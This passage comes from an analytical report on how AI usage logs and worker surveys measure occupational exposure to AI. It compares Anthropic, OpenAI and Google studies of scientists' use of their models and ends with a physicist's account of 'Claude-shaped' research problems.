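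| Checking entries for errors | 14% | 1 | With a person | 14 points | 7 points |
| Updating a record of finished work | 16% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 8 points | 0 |
| Filing paper documents | 10% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 82% | 67% |

The gap is much wider in most fields. Computing and mathematical occupations have a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, such as cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, because their tasks appeared too rarely in the logs to meet the minimum.

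Part of the gap comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation but always worked through the task with it, the observed exposure would be only 50%. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge making many such choices, including how much use is enough and how to treat tasks with similar descriptions. They found that the ranking of occupations stayed almost the same under many alternatives. The size of the gap could still depend on these choices, since halving every occupation's score would leave the ranking unchanged.

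### Why a feasible task may be missing from the log

Eloundou's raters scored the task of authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as fully feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do this task, but they agree that a language model could in theory speed it up.

The task may show zero usage for many reasons. The law may require a qualified person to approve the refill, or Claude may have no access to the patient's records. Checking Claude's work might take as long as doing the task by hand. Clinics may use another company's AI. As with any missing task, staff may never have thought of trying it, or too few may have tried it for the task to count. Claude may also be bad at the task. Only this last reason would be evidence about what Claude can do, and the zero doesn't show which reason applies.

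Tasks the raters considered feasible account for 97% of Claude usage, and tasks that a language model could speed up without extra software account for 68%. This agreement supports the ratings less strongly than it appears to, because if users shared the raters' mistaken belief that AI couldn't do a task, they wouldn't try it, and the log would contain no evidence against the rating. The remaining 3% of usage went to tasks rated infeasible, which count as zero in observed exposure however often people use Claude for them.

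### Adjusting for who uses the platform

The gap also depends on who Claude's customers are. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares each occupation's share of Claude conversations with its share of US employment. Computing and mathematical work makes up about a third of consumer conversations but 3.4% of employment. Food preparation makes up 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

Yin and Ogut took a measure of occupations' exposure to AI, based on Massenkoff and McCrory's, and weighted each occupation by its employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The new ranking partly reflects the size of each occupation, so it doesn't mean that AI can do more of a cashier's work than a programmer's.

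The choice of weights affects conclusions about jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US government projects slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. Reweighting weakened that relationship by 45%. But reweighting can't correct for which tasks people within an occupation bring to Claude, because no representative source records how workers divide their time among the same detailed tasks.

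### What Claude users say AI can do

Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey of Claude users in April 2026. The survey linked each of about 9,700 respondents to a random selection of up to 20 of their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, choosing from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". This estimate is called *reported exposure*.

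Reported exposure tends to be higher in occupations where observed and theoretical exposure are higher. It is consistently above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure. Anthropic suggests two reasons why it exceeds observed exposure: not everyone does every task in their occupation, and the survey mainly reaches people who use AI more.

The two reasons probably work together. Suppose an occupation has ten equally long tasks and Claude's logs cover three of them, or 30%. A worker who does only five of the tasks, including those three, could correctly report 60%. Another worker might do five tasks that include none of the three and report 0%. If both answered the survey, the average would still be 30%. The average rises only if people whose work suits AI are more likely to respond.

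A worker may also believe that AI could do a task she has never given it, which would raise reported exposure but not observed exposure. Anthropic converted each answer to the midpoint of its band. If the bands are equally wide, an answer of "almost none" counts as 10%, while observed exposure can be zero.

Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. If managers used Claude as often as other respondents did, at most about one in six of their sessions could have counted as management. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other kinds of work, and many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks. The classification may also contribute to the gap by counting a manager's request for help with a budget spreadsheet as a financial analyst's task.

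The survey doesn't represent workers in general. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users but excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Both the survey and the log leave out people who don't use Claude, which is the largest gap in each.

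### A survey that includes people who don't use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, including people who don't use AI. The survey had four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 responses in each. Participants came from a commercial online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers so that the sample matched official statistics on age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

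O*NET lists too many tasks to ask every worker about all of them, so workers gave their occupation, saw its ten most important work activities, and selected the ones they did. Workers who used generative AI then marked the activities they regularly used it for. From these answers, the researchers could calculate an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. A usage log can't provide this rate because it doesn't include people who did the task without AI.

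By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The tasks with the highest rates of AI use, both at 61%, were reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports. Some tasks had a rate of zero, including driving trucks and recording service or repair activities, though a language model could plausibly help with the recording. A zero may reflect a small sample, since a task needed only 20 answers to appear in the results. If one in ten people used AI for a task, a group of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight.

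In the logs, 30% of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, but in the survey, under 1% were in occupations where fewer than one in ten workers use AI. The survey measure is much easier to meet because it counts using AI for any part of a job, while observed exposure requires regular work-related use for a specific task on one company's service. Still, zero observed exposure doesn't mean that nobody in the occupation uses AI.

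### How well exposure predicts adoption

Bick and colleagues tested how much of the difference in adoption the theoretical scores could explain. Eloundou and colleagues produced three versions of these scores, which differ in how they treat tasks that need extra software.

| Tasks that need extra software count as | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
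| Not exposed | 5% | 7% |
| Half exposed | 40% | 34% |
| Fully exposed | 50% | 44% |

The version that assumes a language model without extra software is nearly useless as a guide to current adoption. The broadest version does much better but still leaves half of the variation across occupations unexplained. The largest errors have a pattern. Here, the prediction is the adoption rate that would be typical for an occupation with that exposure score:

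| Occupation | Actual adoption | Predicted adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Data entry keyers | 27% | 56% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |

Many of the occupations with unexpectedly low adoption are clerical. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, follow fixed procedures or handle confidential data. Workers in occupations with unexpectedly high adoption tend to have more freedom over how they work. That freedom can't easily explain every case, and the figure for construction equipment operators may partly reflect which operators join an online survey panel.

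Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%, yet only 27% of those surveyed use generative AI at work. Both figures could be right, because observed exposure would include invoices that a company sends to Claude through the API without involving a keyer. The survey covers only people who still work as keyers and only the AI they know they are using, so it would miss work that software had already taken over.

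### Why people who do the same task differ

In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. More than 40% of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 20%, but fewer than 3% have a rate of at least 50%, and none has a rate above 70%.

In the earlier example, users never submitted tasks of kind C. Bick and colleagues' results suggest that few broad types of office work go unattempted like this. About three-quarters of tasks, weighted by how many people do them, had an adoption rate of at least 10%. A large log should therefore contain some attempts at most types of task, although the people who use AI may give it easier or harder versions than those their colleagues do by hand.

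Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding each person's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education add very little. A task can therefore be missing from someone's log because she rarely uses AI for anything, even if a colleague uses it for the same task every day.

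Bick and colleagues think learning explains part of this. A worker may have to spend time learning to use AI for one task, after which it is easier to try it on others. Among current users, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. But this difference may also arise because enthusiastic people both start earlier and use AI for more tasks.

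To separate learning from enthusiasm, the researchers predicted each worker's AI use on her other tasks from how often everyone else used AI for those tasks. A 10-point increase in use on other tasks went with an increase of 5 to 7 points on the task being studied. The method assumes that keen AI users don't have different tasks from everyone else in their broad occupational group. When the researchers compared only people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to about 1 point and was too uncertain to support either explanation.

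### Why the survey and the logs disagree

Bick and colleagues also compared the mix of tasks in their survey with published data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The correlation with the survey was only 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

Usage logs and worker surveys will inevitably disagree to some extent because logs measure how much AI is used for a task, while surveys measure how many people use it. The number of chats about a task depends on how many workers do it, what share of them use AI for it and how many chats each user has. Suppose 10% of workers edit text, half of them use AI for it and each has ten chats. Another 40% plan projects, a quarter of them use AI for it and each has one chat. Editing then produces five times as many chats as planning, even though twice as many people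 use AI for planning.

A bigger problem is that classifiers usually have no information about the user's job. An economics professor may ask a chatbot to analyse data for a study. In O*NET, this is part of researching her field, but a classifier given only the chat may label it "analyze data", an activity that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Generic activities then include chats from many occupations. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of AI use in the survey, and only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it.

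The opposite happens with tasks defined by their purpose. Directing an organisation's operations is the largest single use of AI in the survey, at 4.1%, but makes up 0.2% or less of each log. Someone using only the logs might wrongly conclude that people don't use AI for this task, when a third of those who do it use AI for it. The same misclassification would make observed exposure too low for some occupations and too high for others.

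Broader categories reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. When Bick and colleagues combined the 332 activities into 37, the survey's correlation reached 0.54 with both Claude and ChatGPT but only 0.21 with Copilot. The services' users also differ from the workforce, and the researchers couldn't measure how much this contributed to the disagreement.

### Tasks that workers want to hand over

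Workers may want to use AI for tasks even if they never do so. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they worried about losing their jobs. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do all of it.

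Workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate each task, assuming that it would succeed, so the ratings reflect what they wanted rather than what they expected. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. In 69% of answers with a rating of 3 or more, workers said automation would free time for more valuable work. When workers described how they might use AI in their daily work, however, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45% of this group doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable enough.

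The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of Claude.ai usage in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues conclude that usage lags behind what workers want and may reflect early adopters. The figure alone isn't enough to show this, because 1.26% would be roughly proportional if those occupations employed about 1% of workers. The estimate also depends on uncertain matching of chats to tasks, and the data predate most of the AI agents that people use now.

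The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and the online work sites Prolific and Upwork, so the participants may be more comfortable with AI than most workers. Shao and colleagues separately asked 52 AI specialists how well AI could do the tasks, and the specialists thought AI couldn't yet handle some of the tasks well that workers most wanted to automate.

### Errors in what people report

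Surveys can identify tasks that people do without AI, but they rely on people noticing and remembering their AI use. People may forget a two-minute request or not realise that their email program uses a language model to suggest replies. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. They also omit tasks outside an occupation's top ten, and people may disagree about what "regularly" means.

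People's views of themselves can affect their answers too. In Anthropic's survey, workers with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work than people in their first year. The experienced workers may have skills that AI lacks, as Anthropic suggests, but they may also be reluctant to think a machine could replace them. Respondents also worried more about colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own. Large majorities reported gains in speed and quality, but in experiments by Yu and colleagues, people greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them.

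Researchers who survey one profession, such as scientists, can ask about its tasks in more detail, but they are still recording what people believe AI can do. None of these surveys included a check of the AI's answers. If a receptionist says AI could handle half her work, a researcher would have to give AI that work to find out whether she is right.

Tasks outside work are even harder to cover. In May 2026, 55% of the adults in Bick and colleagues' survey used generative AI outside their jobs, while 45% of workers used it at work. But the survey's task questions, like O*NET, covered only paid work. Neither the log nor the survey will include personal tasks that people never bring to an AI, such as disputing a parking fine or choosing a care home.

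## Scientific research: which tasks scientists bring to AI and which they do not

In autumn 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their AI systems. Research includes many kinds of work, from running experiments to drafting papers, so it is a good field for studying which tasks people give to AI and which they do themselves. All three studies found that scientists use AI heavily for writing. Their results differ on how much scientists use it for reading and for analysing data, partly because the companies counted different people and sorted their requests differently.

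### Anthropic's list of research tasks

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,049 research sessions on the company's consumer plans. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), 128,914 of them came from Claude's chat and Cowork products and 78,135 from Claude Code, all between 2 August and 30 September 2026. One classifier identified which sessions were scientific research, and another assigned each of those to a field, a subfield and one task.

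The tasks come from SciNet, a database that Lukas Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, built with Cristian Alamos. It lists 7,262 research tasks in 318 subfields, with an estimate of the hours researchers spend on each per year. Language models wrote the task descriptions in the style of O*NET (Althoff, *SciNet*, 2026).

The classifier often picked the wrong task because so many were similar. Anthropic tested it on 5,000 artificial transcripts written to match known labels. It chose the right field for 83% of them and the right task for 69%. About half the transcripts contained wording from the label, and accuracy on the other half was 64%. When Anthropic kept only sessions the classifier was confident about, the study's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. The results for broad groups of tasks are therefore more reliable than those for any single task.

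Fields with more researchers generally had more Claude sessions, with some large exceptions. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but computer science accounted for 11.9% of Claude sessions and 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine had fewer sessions than their numbers of researchers would suggest. Chemists spend much of their time in laboratories, and medical researchers spend much of theirs with patients.

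### Use compared with research time

A task may appear often in a log only because researchers spend a lot of time on it. Anthropic therefore compared each task's share of sessions with its share of research time. Research time excludes teaching, peer review and other work that SciNet doesn't count as research, which together take up an estimated 63.4% of researchers' hours. The table combines figures from Park and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026):

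| Type of task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Four other types | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Writing made up twice as large a share of scientists' Claude use as of their research time, and drafting manuscripts was the most common single task on both products. Data gathering's share of Claude use was less than half its share of research time. Much data gathering is physical, such as taking samples from patients, although scientists may use Claude heavily to collect data online.

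Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists about which activities matter most to the results of their research. They ranked ideas and hypotheses first and data gathering second. These are the two types of task in the table that users brought to Claude least, relative to the research time they take. But the respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, where gathering data often means running an experiment. Computer science accounts for a large share of the logged sessions, so the survey and the log describe different groups of researchers. Scientists also may not want help with the tasks they consider important.

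Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves and that others think current AI is not good enough at it. The count may also miss some work on ideas, because each session gets only one task label. A scientist might start by asking Claude to plot her measurements and end by discussing why two of them look odd. If one in ten data analysis and writing sessions on Claude included some work on ideas, such work would appear in about 11% of all sessions instead of 4.2%.

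The share was 8% in a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers that entered beta on 30 June. Its users may differ from other scientists on Claude, or the product may encourage them to ask for ideas. Either way, the models' abilities alone can't explain the low share on ordinary Claude.

### What the capability score can show

The study's most relevant result for judging AI's abilities compares use with a score for *theoretical AI capability*, which estimates what AI could do with each task, like the theoretical exposure scores for other occupations. Compared with their share of research time, tasks in the top fifth by score had about twice the share of use on Claude and four times the share on Claude Code. Scientists hardly used either product for tasks in the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical work.

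The scores in this comparison are a language model's ratings of how capable AI would be at each task, not test results. The comparison therefore shows that scientists use Claude for tasks that a language model rated as suitable for AI. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it summarises the finding as scientists using AI most where it already performs well.

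Physical tasks account for part of the pattern. Suppose they take up 30% of research time and have no sessions, and researchers divide their sessions among the other tasks in proportion to time. Each of the other tasks would then have a share of sessions about 1.4 times its share of research time (1 divided by 0.7), even if ability had no influence on how people chose among them. This would explain a good part of the twofold result on Claude, but much less of the fourfold result on Claude Code.

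Among tasks that researchers do on a computer, the score and the log could match because users and raters share the same beliefs about AI, which may also be why the exposure ratings match Claude's logs. If scientists wrongly believed that Claude was bad at designing experiments, and the scoring model made the same mistake, the task would have both a low score and low use.

If scientists use Claude heavily for a task, that is some evidence that it is useful for the task, unless its mistakes are hard to notice. Scientists who keep using Claude to clean data, for example, can see whether the result works, and many would presumably stop if it usually failed. Light use is much weaker evidence that Claude is bad at a task.

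How easy a task's result is to check could also affect both its SciNet rating and how often it appears in the usage log. SciNet rates how well each task suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for good ones. Anthropic uses these ratings to help explain which tasks AI does well. Reinforcement learning works best when results are easy to check, and scientists have reason to bring such tasks to Claude whether or not it does them better.

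Errors in the time estimates could add to the apparent link between score and use. The estimates come from SciNet, which its creators built with language models. If cleaning data actually takes 10% of research time but SciNet's estimate is 5%, a 10% share of sessions would look like twice the expected use. If the scoring model also rates data cleaning as easy for AI, perhaps because it underestimates the work involved, the low time estimate would strengthen the correlation.

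A direct test would have Claude attempt a random sample of SciNet's computer-based tasks, including those that few people bring, and have specialists grade the results. If usage matched the grades more closely than it matched the scores, users would seem to know something about Claude's real abilities. Researchers could also track usage after a new model improves at one kind of task. If usage rose only months later, once people had heard about the improvement, expectations would be the better explanation.

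Anthropic's estimates of how much AI could speed up research depend heavily on these lightly used tasks. In its economic model, AI's current abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, while automating every non-physical step would raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. Anthropic presents these as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. The two scenarios differ because of computer-based work that the model assumes AI can't yet do, and usage logs contain little evidence about how soon AI will be able to do it.

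### How OpenAI's and Google's studies differ

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a free OpenAI plan. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives the shares as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. The data cover over 580,000 messages from ChatGPT and Codex.

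In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) started with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, from people in all kinds of work. They used classifiers to remove personal and educational requests and then pick out scientific work. They found that scientists mainly used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. The study also included a survey of 637 scientists and a list of more than 2,600 AI models built for specific scientific purposes, such as predicting protein structures.

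| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use | People on consumer plans doing research | Academics on a free research plan | Gemini users doing scientific work |
| What it counts | Sessions | Messages, averaged across scientists | Interactions |
| Most common uses | Data analysis and writing | Reading and writing | Analysis, coding and manuscripts |
| Scientists surveyed | 528 | 251 | 637 |

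The studies agree most closely on writing, which made up 32% of Claude sessions and 27% of the average OpenAI participant's messages. Reading is harder to compare. Anthropic's four named task types cover all but 18.6% of Claude sessions, so reading could match OpenAI's 28% only if the classifier counted some of it under one of those types, such as data gathering. Google's filter for educational requests may also have removed some scientists' questions about unfamiliar methods, which OpenAI would count as reading and learning.

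Differences in categories may also explain some of the gap in data analysis. OpenAI has separate categories for writing code and analysing data, so a biologist's request for a script to compare two groups of mice could fall into either. Anthropic would probably count the same request as data analysis, because SciNet's tasks describe the purpose of the work.

OpenAI's averages give every scientist equal weight, while Anthropic counts sessions, so heavy users have more influence on its figures. If the heaviest users mostly analyse data, their sessions would raise the share of data analysis in Anthropic's study but have little effect on the share in OpenAI's.

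OpenAI's participants are also an unusual group. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and a planned lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 places. A lottery makes those chosen similar to other eligible applicants, but not to scientists who never applied. Applicants had to work at institutions with a high level of research activity, and those selected could invite up to four colleagues. The study compares seven fields, from biology to physics, and does not include the social sciences, which had more Claude sessions than their number of researchers would suggest.

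This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), an OpenAI report from January, before the programme existed, also found that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculations. ChatGPT's users may bring it different work, or do their analysis in Codex. According to OpenAI, researchers use ChatGPT more for ideas, knowledge and communication, and Codex more for code and analysis. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar role to Codex, and data analysis was much more common there than on Claude. The products included in a study therefore affect which tasks seem typical of scientists, just as the Asta dataset consists of literature questions because its tools were built for them.

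### Ideas, checking and work outside the chatbot

OpenAI reports that 68% of its participants used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while only a small share of Claude sessions were about ideas. Both results could be true of the same scientists, because the 68% is a share of people and includes anyone who sent at least three such messages. Participants sent about 320 scientific messages each on average, and someone who sent that many could reach the threshold with about 1% of them.

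Most of these requests left the main idea to the scientist. In about 36% of messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in another 35% they gave it a specific question to work on. In about 23%, they asked it to propose a research question. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked AI for proposals more often when exploring a new direction than when developing a particular question. A single category for ideas combines these different requests, so a large share of messages in it would not necessarily show that AI can find good research questions.

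Physical experiments are scarce in the logs, but they may still affect how scientists use AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of respondents to Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. A scientist in this position may stop asking AI for ideas, even good ones, because she has no time to test more.

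Among scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that the time needed for checking affects how useful AI is in different fields. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about it.

In OpenAI's log, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when a task required more expertise. ChatGPT's answers may have been worse on expert tasks, or scientists may have taken more care with those tasks.

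Some tasks may also be missing from a chatbot's logs because scientists give them to another kind of AI. Google's respondents used specialised scientific models about as much as they used coding assistants. These models mostly make predictions, generate data or classify it, which overlaps little with what people ask Gemini to do. If a chemist uses a specialised model every day to predict how a molecule behaves, that use won't appear in the logs of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

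OpenAI's survey respondents estimated that coding for research would take nearly three times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), which relays a report in *Nature*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts such estimates. Glynn argues that people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity poorly. Other critics pointed out that everyone in the study was interested in using AI, and that nobody could check the classifier's labels by hand because OpenAI's team did not read the messages.

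Xu also reports that more than a quarter of OpenAI's participants used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban this in peer review. Anthropic's main sample covers only core research tasks, so it excludes such work. Someone who read only that study could wrongly conclude that scientists don't use AI for it.

### A physicist looks for "Claude-shaped" problems

Most scientists start with a problem and decide whether AI might help. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he instead stopped trying to make Claude work like a physicist and let it look for problems that suited it.

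According to DeepTech深科技's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后* (2026), a Harvard physics professor had tried the usual approach earlier in the year, writing a physics paper with Claude Opus 4.5. It took two weeks instead of the usual year, but he had to correct the text line by line and repeatedly steer Claude out of dead ends. He concluded that what scientists want from AI is a poor match for what it does well. In his view, Claude was well suited to problems that had held up a field for years even though mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists already had a method for solving them. Claude can find and apply such methods because it knows a little about every field, writes code well and reads papers quickly.

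Schwartz and 19 collaborators began with about 400 candidate problems and completed 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months. These manuscripts are weak evidence that Claude can do research in almost any subject, because they represent only about 9% of the candidates, and the team had already looked for candidates that suited Claude. The team may have dropped some of the others because they were dull or because time ran out. Without knowing why each was dropped, we can conclude only that Claude could have solved at least 9% of the candidates.

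Schwartz also favoured problems whose answers are easy to check. His project began with difficult integrals from particle physics, where anyone can run two short programs and compare the answers digit by digit. Claude made many mistakes in physics, but he could spot them. In other fields he could not tell whether a supposed breakthrough was real, so he asked specialists.

They usually found the calculations correct but the results uninteresting. In ecology, for example, Claude solved an equation from 2005 that tests whether chance alone could explain which tree species thrive in a forest. Nobody had solved it for a large set of real data before. On Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the mix of trees was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the method but said the result would not interest most ecologists, because they already knew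 that chance was not the whole explanation. He suggested subtracting the effect of chance and studying what remained, which led to a new model of how trees live and die.

A model grading the original session's transcript would probably have rated it a success, even though ecologists didn't need the answer. The scientific value came largely from O'Dwyer choosing a better question. The geneticist Michael Desai similarly redirected a project on rare mutations towards the links between neighbouring ones. Claude then helped find that a process called gene conversion explains about 95% of the departures from the standard model of ancestry.

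Scientists use AI for some work that would hardly have been done without it. With two economists, Schwartz built a system that reran the data and code behind 4,452 papers from five leading economics journals and compared almost every number with the published tables. It found at least one mismatch in 3,460 of the papers. Few researchers would spend years doing this by hand, so it would account for almost none of the research time in a list like SciNet. A log with many such sessions would therefore show far more AI use for this task than you would expect from the time researchers spend on it.
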